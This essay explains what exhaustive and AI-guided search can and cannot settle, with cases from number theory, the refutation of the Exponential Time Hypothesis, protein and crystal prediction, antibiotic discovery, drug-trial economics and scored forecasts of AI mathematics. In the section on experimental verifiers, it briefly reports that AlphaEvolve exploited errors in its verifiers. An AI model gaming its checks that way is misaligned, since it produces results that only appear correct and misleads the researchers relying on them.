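The *Collatz problem* starts with any positive whole number. If it is even, halve it, and if it is odd, multiply it by 3 and add 1, then repeat. Starting from 7, we get 22, 11, 34, 17, 52, 26, 13, 40, 20, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1. David Barina's project has checked every number up to 2⁷¹, about 2.4 × 10²¹.

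Search has even less to offer on Collatz than on Goldbach, where finding a single exception would disprove the conjecture. A number that never reaches 1 might enter a different loop, which we could check, or it might grow forever. Running the rule could never confirm that it grows forever, because the sequence might still come back down later. Such a counterexample would need its own proof, much like the Busy Beaver machines that never stop.

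The best reason to believe Goldbach's conjecture is that the primes thin out slowly, so larger even numbers should have more ways of being a sum of two primes. For even numbers near 4 × 10¹⁸, a standard estimate predicts more than 10¹⁵ ways, and an exception would have none. Checking cases still matters because it covers the small numbers, where exceptions would be most likely.

### What a long run of successes is worth

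The *Mertens conjecture* is the standard cautionary example. A whole number scores 0 if a square larger than 1 divides it. Otherwise it scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The scores from 1 to 10 add up to −1, because 1, 6 and 10 score +1, the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7 score −1, and 4, 8 and 9 score 0. In 1897 Franz Mertens, who had a table up to 10,000, conjectured that the total up to any x above 1 stays between −√x and √x.

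The Mertens conjecture says that for every x above 1, the sum of the Möbius function up to x is smaller than √x in absolute value. Computations up to 10¹⁶ have found no exception, and after the first few hundred numbers the sum never exceeds 0.6 times √x in absolute value. The conjecture would have implied the Riemann hypothesis, but Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved in 1985 that it is false.

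Odlyzko and te Riele disproved the Mertens conjecture without finding a number where it fails. The conjecture was that the sum of the Möbius function up to x, divided by √x, stays between −1 and 1 for every x above 1. A formula expresses this ratio as a sum of waves, one for each pair of zeros of the zeta function. Each wave is small, but if enough of them peak together, the sum exceeds 1. Odlyzko and te Riele calculated 2,000 zeros very precisely and used a computer to find where many peaks nearly coincide. This was also a search, but they searched through alignments of waves instead of whole numbers, and used the formula to decide where to look. In 2006 Tadej Kotnik and te Riele showed that the first failure occurs before a certain number with about 7 × 10³⁹ digits.

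The checks provided almost no evidence because the quantity grows so slowly. Number theorists expect the extremes of the total, divided by √x, to grow like a small power of ln ln ln x, which is 1.28 when x is 10¹⁶ and only about 4.5 at the 2006 limit. Extending the checks from 10,000 to 10¹⁶ multiplied the number of cases by a trillion but raised the triple logarithm by only about 0.5.

A similar pattern concerns a standard estimate of how many primes there are up to x. *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, on plusbeauxjours' personal website, reports that the estimate never falls below the true count up to 10¹⁹, but that mathematicians have proved it does near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶. For both patterns, theory pointed to a distant exception, whereas for Goldbach's conjecture it predicts that exceptions become less likely. These predictions are a better guide to whether a pattern holds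 than the number of cases checked.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Complexity theorists have tried to determine how much searching is unavoidable in general. Their standard problem is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula with at most three options in each clause can be satisfied. Trying every assignment of n variables takes 2ⁿ tests, and better algorithms have reduced this to about 1.31ⁿ. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, is the conjecture that such improvements must stop at some base above 1. A stronger version is that the best possible base approaches 2 as the number of options allowed in each clause grows.

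Both are false. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm for formulas with any fixed number of options per clause. Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives its running time as roughly 2 to the power of a constant times n log log n / √(log n). Since log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, for any c above 1 the algorithm is faster than cⁿ once n is large enough. The algorithm also counts the solutions. Anthropic published its own algorithm, which an internal Claude model had discovered, in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both companies produced Lean proofs.

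Simpler proofs from Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali followed within days. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary 18-page proof. In *An elementary refutation of ETH*, Cook (2026) quotes them as saying that the main ideas were their own, although they used ChatGPT extensively to explore constructions and formalise sketches.

None of this makes real solvers faster. Under the generous assumption that the constant in the exponent is 1 and the logarithms are base 2, the exponent for a formula with a million variables would fall from 1,000,000 to about 967,000. For the 7,825 variables of the Pythagorean triples problem, the exponent would be slightly larger than that of exhaustive search.

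The real algorithm does much worse at such sizes. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used OpenAI's settings to calculate the size at which it stops being an exhaustive search. For the version with the best bound, that size is 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such a formula. The colouring question for 43 points has 903 variables and about 1.9 million clauses, so the algorithm would try all 2⁹⁰³ colourings. Szeider's figures apply only to OpenAI's versions, and later ones may have lower thresholds.

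In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat clause learning in practice. Clause-learning solvers have no comparable guarantee, but they do well because real formulas have structure that the worst cases lack. These solvers reason by resolution, and Chvátal and Szemerédi proved that resolution needs exponentially many steps on some random formulas with three literals per clause. The new algorithm needs fewer steps than that when n is large enough, so it must reason differently, and tuning a clause-learning solver could never have produced this result.

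According to Computational Complexity, the refutation doesn't give a faster method for the travelling salesman problem either, where the best methods still take about 2ⁿ steps for n cities. We can translate that problem into 3-SAT, but the translation has so many more variables than there are cities that the saving disappears.

The theorists lost a foundation for other results. They had used the hypothesis to show, for example, that no method can find k mutual acquaintances among n people much faster than by trying every group of k. That claim may still be true, but it now needs another proof.

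The evidence for such assumptions was thinner than their wide use suggested. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes notes, written about two years earlier, on the similar belief that no method can search a list of n numbers for three that add up to zero in much fewer than n² steps. The first reason given is that many people had tried and failed to find such a method, which "is not mathematical evidence but it is worth noting." Similar attempts over 27 years had failed to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

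## Search in the natural sciences

A program or a patient reader could check the answers to the problems described so far, but biologists and chemists usually need an experiment to learn whether a candidate works. Search has had large successes in biology and chemistry too, mostly where earlier experiments had produced plenty of data or where calculations predict experimental results well.

### When the verifier is an experiment

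A computer confirms a good colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 in about a second and gives the same result every time. To find out whether a drug works, researchers have to make the compound, test it in cells and animals, and then give it to people. This takes years, and a useful drug can fail a small trial by chance.

Researchers cannot test millions of candidates by experiment, so they search using a computed score that stands in for what they want. For example, they use a crystal's calculated energy to estimate whether a chemist can make it. AlphaEvolve exploited errors in verifiers, but even a correctly calculated score can mislead a search, because it measures something other than the goal.

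Suppose that one compound in 10,000 works, and that a model flags 90% of the compounds that work and 1% of those that don't. In a library of a million compounds, the model flags 90 good ones and 9,999 bad ones, so the laboratory has to test about 112 compounds for each one that works. A library of 100 million contains a hundred times as many good compounds, but the laboratory still has to test about 112 for each. A stricter cutoff helps only if good compounds still tend to score higher than bad ones near the top of the list.

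*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) describes what researchers can claim from each kind of evidence. If a proof checker accepts a proof, they can say that the theorem holds as stated. When a model predicts a protein's shape, they can say that the model supports that shape, but not that the protein does a particular job. Much of the argument over the cases below is about researchers or companies moving from the weaker kind of claim to the stronger one.

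### AlphaFold and the Protein Data Bank

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. If each of 100 amino acids could take just three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. A computer can't try them all, and in the 1960s Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a real protein folds far too quickly to find its shape that way.

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, is a neural network that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. Its second version learned from about 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that laboratories have been filling since 1971. It also relies on an older idea from biology. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so we can guess which parts of the chain are close together by comparing related proteins from many species.

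Methods for predicting protein shapes are tested in a contest called CASP, which has run every two years since 1994. Organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published, and teams predict the shapes without seeing the results. As with First Proof, the organisers fix the list beforehand and count the failures. In 2020 AlphaFold's typical error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method (Jumper and colleagues, 2021).

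AlphaFold predicts protein shapes without generating and testing large numbers of them, so it would be wrong to call it brute search. But it depended on experiments, because it learned from the roughly 170,000 experimental structures in the Protein Data Bank. The archive's managers have assumed a cost of about $100,000 per structure, and at that rate repeating them all would cost about $17 billion. Few other fields have an archive of that size in a standard format, with a question that the same data can answer.

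DeepMind released predictions for more than 200 million proteins in 2022, and laboratories will never check most of them. AlphaFold assigns a confidence score to each part of a structure, and in its predictions for human proteins about 58% of the amino acids had scores that were at least fairly high. Terwilliger and colleagues (2023) compared predictions with experimental data and found that many matched very closely, but some differed noticeably even where the confidence score was very high. They recommended treating the predictions as unusually good hypotheses. These are enough for many purposes, and biologists can still do the experiment when they need certainty about a protein.

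### GNoME's 2.2 million crystals

Google DeepMind's GNoME searched for new crystals, counting a crystal as stable if its atoms could not reach a lower energy by separating into a mixture of other substances. Suppose pure A and pure B have energy 0 and the compound AB has energy −1 per atom. A mixture of A and AB with three A atoms for each B atom then has energy −0.5 per atom. A candidate A₃B with energy −0.4 per atom would tend to break up into that mixture, whereas one with −0.6 would be stable.

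Merchant and colleagues (2023) describe a loop with four steps:

1. A program proposes candidates, for instance by swapping elements in known crystals.
2. A neural network predicts their energies and discards most of them.
3. A slower program calculates the energies of the rest with an approximate form of quantum mechanics.
4. The network learns from the results before the next round.

At first, fewer than 6% of the crystals that reached the third step were stable. After six rounds, more than 80% were.

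GNoME's search found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with everything known before. When the team also compared the new structures with one another, 381,000 remained stable, or about 17%. Researchers had previously known of about 48,000 stable crystals. By the time the paper came out, other laboratories had made 736 of the new crystals, or 0.2% of the 381,000. Those laboratories weren't following GNoME's predictions, so the matches are good evidence that the predictions can be right. They don't show what share of the list chemists could make, because hardly anyone had tried to make the rest.

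Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri (2024), two materials chemists, found little sign in the list of compounds that were at once new, believable and useful. Many differ from a known material only by a swap of similar elements. Others contain radioactive elements such as promethium, which are too scarce for practical use. The calculation also gives each element its own place in the crystal, while in real materials similar elements often mix at random. A compound listed as new and ordered may therefore turn out to be a familiar disordered one when somebody makes it.

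In 2023 the team at A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported making 41 of 58 predicted compounds in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the results and argued that A-Lab had discovered nothing new, and that about two thirds of the successes were probably known materials with disordered atoms. The robots could mix and heat powders quickly, but the weak point seems to have been the software that had to identify the products from X-ray measurements. Li cites A-Lab as an example of how much work it takes to interpret experiments, even when they are automated.

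The critics' objection about usefulness is partly unfair, since GNoME's score didn't measure usefulness. A company that wants a better battery can filter the 381,000 crystals for ones that might conduct lithium, as Merchant and colleagues did. But each filter is another computed score, so the company would still have to test whether the battery works.

### Halicin and later antibiotics

The first laboratory test for a possible antibiotic is cheap. Researchers add the compound to bacteria in a dish and measure whether the bacteria grow. Stokes and colleagues (2020) tested 2,335 compounds on the gut bacterium *E. coli*, and 120 of them, about 5%, stopped it from growing. They trained a neural network on the results and used it to score 6,111 existing drugs and drug candidates. Of the 99 with the best scores, 51 stopped the bacteria from growing, compared with two of the 63 with the worst scores.

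One of the 51 was a former diabetes drug candidate, which the team named halicin. It looked unlike existing antibiotics and cured infections in mice. The team then scored more than 107 million molecules from an online library and chose 23 to test, eight of which worked. The table lists two later projects that also involved James Collins of MIT.

| Search | Scored or designed by computer | Tested in the laboratory | Active |
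|---|---|---|---|
| Existing drugs, 2020 (halicin) | 6,111 | 99 | 51 |
| Online library, 2020 | 107 million | 23 | 8 |
| Drugs against *Acinetobacter*, 2023 (abaucin) | 6,680 | 240 | 9 |
| Molecules designed by AI, 2025 | 36 million | 24 | 7 |

The number of active compounds found depended very little on the size of the search. The online library was more than 17,000 times as large as the collection of existing drugs, but it produced fewer active compounds because the team tested fewer of its molecules. The larger libraries provided more variety. The team wanted molecules unlike known antibiotics because bacteria are less likely to be resistant to such molecules already, and a small collection contains few of them.

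Six years later, halicin does not appear to have entered a human trial. Killing bacteria in a dish does not show that a compound is safe or that it reaches the infection, and someone has to be willing to pay to find out. Basecamp Research, a company that sells AI models for designing antibiotics, says that the drug industry has largely retreated from the field. Its chief executive also says that researchers can now design successful new antibiotics "in minutes, not years", which, if true, would cut the cost of what was already the cheapest stage of development.

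### A repeating pattern in viral DNA

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude agents had found an unusual enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The search concerned *reverse transcriptases*, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Biologists had programs for searching DNA databases, but Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that these programs look only for features specified in advance. An expert might notice other features, but can't read billions of sequences.

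Anthropic gave agents a prompt and let them decide what looked interesting. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes how the agents collected more than 200,000 enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. The run took about 950 agent sessions and 21.5 hours. In one virus, an agent looking at the raw DNA beside an enzyme's gene noticed a long row of evenly spaced repeats, each about 200 letters. The layout resembles CRISPR, in which a row of repeats stores the guides that direct an enzyme to its target. Anthropic named the system ART.

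No program can score whether a stretch of DNA is new and interesting, so the agents used their own judgement instead of a verifier, and people then read the 20 reports. In the laboratory, human scientists showed that when the virus infects a cell, the repeats appear as separate short RNA molecules, so the repeats probably have a function. They have not shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knows what the system is for.

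Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says that his team had already found it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), he first came across these enzymes in 2022, and his team had known about the repeats for over a year. They had not published, but had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre worries that their information might have gone into training later models, though he told CNN that he can't show this and isn't accusing Anthropic of taking it deliberately. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on user transcripts, that its biology team can't see them, and that it knew of no published description of ART.

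Both sides could be right. The agents could compare their find only with published work, so a pattern that several specialists knew about privately would have looked new. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said that "many of us know about these systems". If Claude found the pattern independently, its search took less than a day to find something that had taken specialists years of work on the same enzymes, which would be impressive even if they found it first.

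The other dispute is about how much people guided the search. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that its scientists gave "only high-level direction". But Bot Mutiny notes that, according to the technical report, the agents ran only the first phase without human intervention. In the second, the scientists directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code. Mestre suspects that people contributed more than the announcement implies, and Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin observed that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. Choosing reverse transcriptases was itself a good idea, since they had already led to useful tools. It narrowed the search much as Elkies's choice of surface did for elliptic curves, though Elkies's choice took far more mathematics.

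Some biologists think the argument about priority misses the point. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) summarises a viral post by one of them, who wrote that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part and the real discovery is working out what it does. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London, who thinks the agents' use of judgement is a real change, agrees that the step from a pattern to useful knowledge is "where most of the work lives". Biologists first noticed the CRISPR repeats in 1987 but did not turn the system into a programmable gene-cutting tool until 2012.

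### Where drug candidates fail

Drug development gives a more detailed picture of what happens after discovery, because companies have to test drugs in a fixed order. Phase 1 trials check safety and dose in a small group, phase 2 trials look for signs that the drug works in patients, and phase 3 trials test this in hundreds or thousands of people. About 70% of drugs get through phase 1, 33% through phase 2 and 25–30% through phase 3, according to US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) figures cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Some industry surveys put phase 3 success above half, and in those surveys phase 2 clearly has the lowest success rate.

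According to the tracker, no drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval as of October 2026. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that succeeded in phase 3 and is due for a decision in early 2027. Whether it counts as an AI drug is disputed, because Nimbus, which discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations.

Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) counted completed trials of AI-discovered molecules. In phase 1, 21 of 24 had succeeded, which is better than the usual rate. In phase 2, four of ten had, which is about average. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, likewise reports that the phase 1 advantage might not last. The samples are small, and companies choose which candidates to enter in trials and which to call AI-discovered.

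Drug-search programs can predict fairly well whether a molecule will bind to its target, dissolve and avoid obvious toxicity, and those properties matter most in phase 1. In phase 2, researchers often learn whether blocking that target helps patients at all. BenevolentAI's eczema drug BEN-2293 was safe in its 2023 trial but did not reduce itching or inflammation. Verge Genomics used AI to choose a target for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and its drug did not advance beyond an early trial.

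Zasocitinib, by contrast, blocks a protein already known to be a good drug target, TYK2. The FDA had approved another company's TYK2 drug for psoriasis in 2022, so researchers only had to search for a better molecule. The best evidence for an AI-chosen target comes from rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for a lung-scarring disease. In a phase 2 trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on placebo lost 20. A larger trial will have to confirm this.

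Investors don't seem discouraged. Dogum reports in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026* that Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of Google DeepMind, raised $5 billion. But he strongly doubts that AI will cure most diseases within ten years.

### What a thousandfold cheaper search saves

Suppose a project costs $100 million, and a new method makes finding candidates a thousand times cheaper while the cost of testing them stays the same. The saving depends on how the $100 million was divided between finding and testing.

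| Share spent on search | Search, before and after | Testing | New total | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $90 million, then $0.09 million | $10 million | $10.09 million | 9.9 times |
| 10% | $10 million, then $0.01 million | $90 million | $90.01 million | 1.1 times |

The same calculations apply to time if testing starts only after the search ends. Making the search free would hardly change either result, because testing alone limits the improvement to 10 times in one case and 1.11 times in the other. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a program gains when one part of it runs faster.

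Protein design may be close to a problem that search can mostly solve, at least up to the first laboratory test. Designing a small protein that binds to a target used to take months. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* says that even with recent design models, experts still need days or weeks to run the whole process. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude does this in a 48-hour session with up to 12,500 GPU-hours. Checking whether a protein binds is then a fairly quick experiment.

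Search accounts for only part of the cost of developing a drug. DiMasi and colleagues (2016) put the total at $2.6 billion, an often-quoted figure, and assigned about $1.1 billion of it to the work before human trials. If search made all of that work a thousand times cheaper, the total would fall to about $1.5 billion, a factor of about 1.75. This overstates the saving, since the $1.1 billion includes making the compounds and testing them in animals.

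Structural biologists had spent most of their money on determining protein shapes in the laboratory. AlphaFold avoided this limit on search because, for many proteins, its predictions are now good enough to use instead, but there is no comparable substitute for clinical trials.

Search could also help by finding better candidates, so that fewer trials fail. We can estimate the possible gain from the FDA's figures, taking 27.5% as the phase 3 success rate. On those figures, a company needs about 3.6 drugs in phase 3 for each one that succeeds, which takes 11 in phase 2 and 16 in phase 1.

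| | Phase 1 trials per success | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's rates | 16 | 11 | 3.6 |
| Phase 1 rate rises from 70% to 87.5% | 13 | 11 | 3.6 |
| Phase 2 rate doubles to 66% | 8 | 5.5 | 3.6 |

Jayatunga and colleagues found that 87.5% of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in phase 1 trials. By itself, that rate saves, for each eventual success, three phase 1 trials, which are the cheapest kind. Doubling the phase 2 success rate would halve the number of phase 1 and phase 2 trials needed per success. To double it, a search would need a score that predicts how a disease responds in people, and most of the data for learning that score would have to come from earlier trials.

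## Forecasting which problems search will solve

Drug developers have no computed score that predicts how a disease will respond to a drug in people, so a faster search helps them little. Several writers have turned observations like this into general rules for predicting which problems search will solve. We can check these rules, and forecasts about particular problems and dates, against the results of 2026.

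### Hassabis's three conditions

Hassabis (2024), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, his Nobel lecture, gave three conditions for a problem that suits AI:

1. The problem has an enormous number of possible combinations.
2. There is a clear objective to optimise.
3. There is plenty of data, an accurate and fast simulator, or both.

Go meets Demis Hassabis's conditions, with about 10¹⁷⁰ positions, a clear winner and a program that can play against itself. Protein folding also meets them, with the Protein Data Bank as the data. But Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, which built the systems that succeeded at both, and he presumably drew his conditions from those successes, so they can't also count as tests of the conditions.

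Problems that were still open when he spoke are a fairer test. One was to place 112 points on a 64 by 64 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. This problem meets all three conditions, and AlphaEvolve found such a placement within a year.

R(5,5) meets the conditions just as well, since a program can count exactly how many groups of five points break the rule. But nobody has found a colouring of 43 points with no violations, probably because none exists. Meeting the conditions doesn't show whether there is a solution to find.

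With the Unique Games Conjecture, the error is in the opposite direction. The conjecture is a claim about every possible fast method, and nobody knew how to measure how close an unfinished proof was to completion. If we count Lean as a clear objective and the mathematical literature as data, almost every open problem in mathematics meets the conditions, so they no longer help us choose between problems.

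Hassabis also made a narrower conjecture, that an ordinary learning algorithm can efficiently model any pattern found in nature. A protein folds in milliseconds, so something in its physics must guide it, and a program can learn what that is. Nothing comparable guides the search for a colouring of 43 points. His conjecture fits the record better, but it covers only the natural sciences.

### Wei's verifier's law

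In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei argued that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. In his view, the ideal task has five properties: everyone agrees on what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the quality of the answer, and answers can be ranked instead of just passing or failing.

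Wei's example is packing 11 hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon, a problem on which AlphaEvolve did well. His law also applies to tasks that are hard to verify. Anyone can propose a new diet in a minute, but finding out whether it helps people takes years, as it does with drugs.

Some problems have answers that are quick to check but still out of reach of search. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them. Checking an answer takes a split second, but no public method can find the primes. Factoring has every property on Wei's list except the last, since a wrong guess gives no measure of how far off it is. Even a graded score may not be enough. AlphaEvolve had one for the discrepancy problem but got stuck, in a case where a longer sequence was not necessarily closer to a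 solution.

Wei expects AI to solve any *solvable* problem with all five properties within a few years. The word "solvable" makes the forecast hard to refute, because if nobody ever finds a suitable colouring of the lines between 43 points, a supporter can say that none exists.

The law works better as a claim about training than about single problems. Wei points out that averaging pass-or-fail marks over many problems gives a graded score. A company can therefore train a model on thousands of theorems whose proofs a computer can check, then give it a conjecture with no partial score. This is probably part of how the Unique Games Conjecture was resolved, although OpenAI has not published enough about its training to confirm it.

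### Discovery as a ranked list

In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman treated new ideas as combinations of old ones. Ten ideas make 45 pairs and 1,000 make 499,500, so the number of combinations soon exceeds anyone's capacity to develop them. GNoME's crystals fit this model well, since laboratories had made only a tiny share of them.

Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and scientific discovery*, modelled a researcher who works down a ranked list of costly tests. If a test costs $1 million and a success is worth $100 million, a test is worth running only if its chance of success is above 1%. A company with 100 candidates, each with a 0.5% chance, would therefore run no tests. Suppose a predictive model then identifies ten candidates with a 4% chance each and puts the rest at about 0.1%. The average chance is the same, but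 the company can now test those ten and have about a one in three chance of at least one success.

This is a good description of the search that found halicin, because the team used a model's ranking to choose which compounds to test. The three economists also conclude that better predictions may achieve little unless someone pays for more testing.

The elliptic curve records fit the model badly, because Elkies and Klagsbrun made progress only after they switched to another family of curves. The model describes how to rank a given list, so researchers can't use it to find out that they have the wrong list.

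### Forecasts with numbers

The seven Millennium Prize Problems are a convenient target for forecasters because the Clay Mathematics Institute fixed the list in 2000. Pagel (2026) recounts in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that only the Poincaré conjecture had been solved by the start of 2026, and that solutions to the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis followed that year with the help of AI.

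*Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, a question by clearthis and Caracoa on the forecasting site Metaculus, asked whether this would happen before July 2025. isinlor (2020) asked whether the next solution would come from AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) asked 339 experts from industry, academia and policy when AI would solve one of the problems or substantially help to. The paper gives the panel's median for 2040, and Bazir, writing for a technology news site, gives the median for 2030.

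Each score in the table is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| Event | Forecast | Happened? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a Millennium problem before July 2025 | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| The next Millennium problem falls to AI (forecast of November 2025) | 38% | Yes | 0.38 |
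| AI solves one or substantially helps by 2030 | 20% | Yes, in 2026 | 0.64 |
| AI solves one or substantially helps by 2040 | 60% | Yes, in 2026 | 0.16 |

These scores count a correct proof as a solution, though the forecasting sites may wait for journals or the Clay Institute to accept a proof before they settle the questions. Even so, forecasters were right that no solution would come by mid-2025, but after that they expected far slower progress than occurred.

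The 20% figure is close to what the historical rate implies. People had solved one problem in 25 years, which gives about an 18% chance of another in the five years to 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the interviewer remarked that one solved problem out of seven is little to go on. The forecaster replied that the question hadn't felt harder than others, but that only the results would show whether it was harder.

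Forecasters were also slow to react to news. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) has stricter terms, since the AI must work alone and a journal must publish the proof. The median answer moved from June 2035 in late 2025 to December 2035 in June 2026, even though an OpenAI model had disproved the unit distance conjecture in May. Only 17 people had answered, so the median is unstable. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that a week before Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, forecasters still expected the problem to stay open until 2035.

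### What mathematicians expected

Gasarch has scored his own forecasts of when the Unique Games Conjecture would be proved. In 2006 he expected a proof by 2011, which was wrong. In 2016 he expected one by 2026, which was right. In January 2026, when he had the most information, he was thinking it would take another 10 to 20 years, but the proof came out that October.

Specialists were no better prepared. Tim Santens wrote in *Proofs and Prompts* that he had thought the quasi-Riemann result was "complete science fiction". Häggström (2026) writes in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that the full Riemann hypothesis, six weeks later, was a huge surprise even to people who had followed the earlier results.

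The editors of Epoch AI's collection of open problems made somewhat better forecasts. Thomas Bloom expected solutions to arrive in batches as new models came out, some of them from people working with AI. Three problems were solved in August, all by people working with AI. Dan Romik predicted at least one "genuinely dramatic" AI proof within a year, and several came within months, though he wrongly expected mostly counterexamples.

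Experts' guesses about whether a conjecture is true affect what they search for. Some guesses are right. In 2009, Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture implying that quantum computers have no enormous advantage on yes-or-no questions about mostly random data, and *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that AI proved it in November 2026. Aaronson also reports that most experts wrongly expected a negative answer to the unitary synthesis problem, which asks whether a suitable table of yes-or-no answers can always help a quantum computer carry out a given operation efficiently. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted by an algorithm that most theorists who relied on the hypothesis had little reason to look for.

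### Counting the results by age

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counts dozens of open problems solved within a few months, by AI or by people with heavy help from it. Herbst (2026), in *167 Years, Then a Week*, adds up how long such problems had been open and gets 26,000 years, answered or claimed in nineteen months. The total is striking but hard to use for forecasting. It gives one very old problem the same weight as many younger ones, and it leaves out the problems that are still open. A count by field has the same weakness, because a field with many solutions may simply have had more problems on the list.

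The Erdős problems form a fixed list, so we can test whether a problem's age helps predict when it will be solved. By a common rule of thumb, a problem open for 30 years has about a 1 in 31 chance of being solved in the next year. Erdős died in 1996, so all 68 conjectures in Epoch AI's benchmark were about 30 years old or more. By this rule, we would expect fewer than 0.4 solutions in two months, but there were 17. Age had been a reasonable guide while people did all the work, but it was no help once they no longer did.

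Famous problems may not have been harder to solve either. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's October release includes apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems ranked as most important. That is 18%, twice OpenAI's 9% success rate on all the problems it tried. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI may not have tried all 500 and some of the proofs may cover only special cases.

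### Aaronson and Fortnow on P versus NP

The P versus NP problem asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. On 25 November, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". Lance Fortnow also believes that P ≠ NP, but he wrote on 3 December in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine".

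VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic version of the conjecture that P ≠ NP. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the *determinant* is ad − bc and the *permanent* is ad + bc. Larger tables have many more terms, but there is still a fast way to compute the determinant. In the 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that VP ≠ VNP, which means that no method using only addition and multiplication can compute the permanent quickly. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of this conjecture on the same day, after theorists had treated it as a warm-up for P versus NP for almost fifty years.

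Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives Anthropic's bound, under which the number of steps must grow at least like 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c. This eventually exceeds any fixed power of n, but only just. If c is 1 and the logarithms are base 2, a table with a million rows needs at least 2⁵⁴ steps, which is less than n³. The best known methods take about 2ⁿ steps.

A result on matrix multiplication moved Aaronson most. OpenAI proved that the fastest possible method for multiplying large n by n matrices takes a number of steps that grows like n^(9/4). Aaronson had never expected that proving the exponent must be above 2 would be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

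Fortnow replies that a proof of P ≠ NP has to rule out every efficient algorithm, including a neural network with any possible settings, and that nobody has a good approach. Mathematicians also know that some approaches can't work. Gasarch mentions the best-known barrier, which involves giving computers a device that instantly answers certain questions. P equals NP with some devices but not others, so an argument that works equally well with any device can't determine whether P equals NP.

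In a comment on Fortnow's post, a reader named Patrick objected that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of research in months. He also pointed out that someone could once have dismissed the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing because a proof has to rule out every possible arrangement, but people proved it.

Patrick's objection to the word "lifetime" is strong, because the Riemann hypothesis was settled only six weeks after a partial result that had itself astonished specialists. Fortnow's view of how much work remains is better supported, since the new limits apply to restricted kinds of computation. Aaronson's "not far" has no date, so nobody can score it yet.

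### A checklist

The record supports five questions:

1. Would a single finite object settle the problem, and is there reason to think that it exists? For the Hadamard matrix of order 668, a rough count suggested plenty of solutions.
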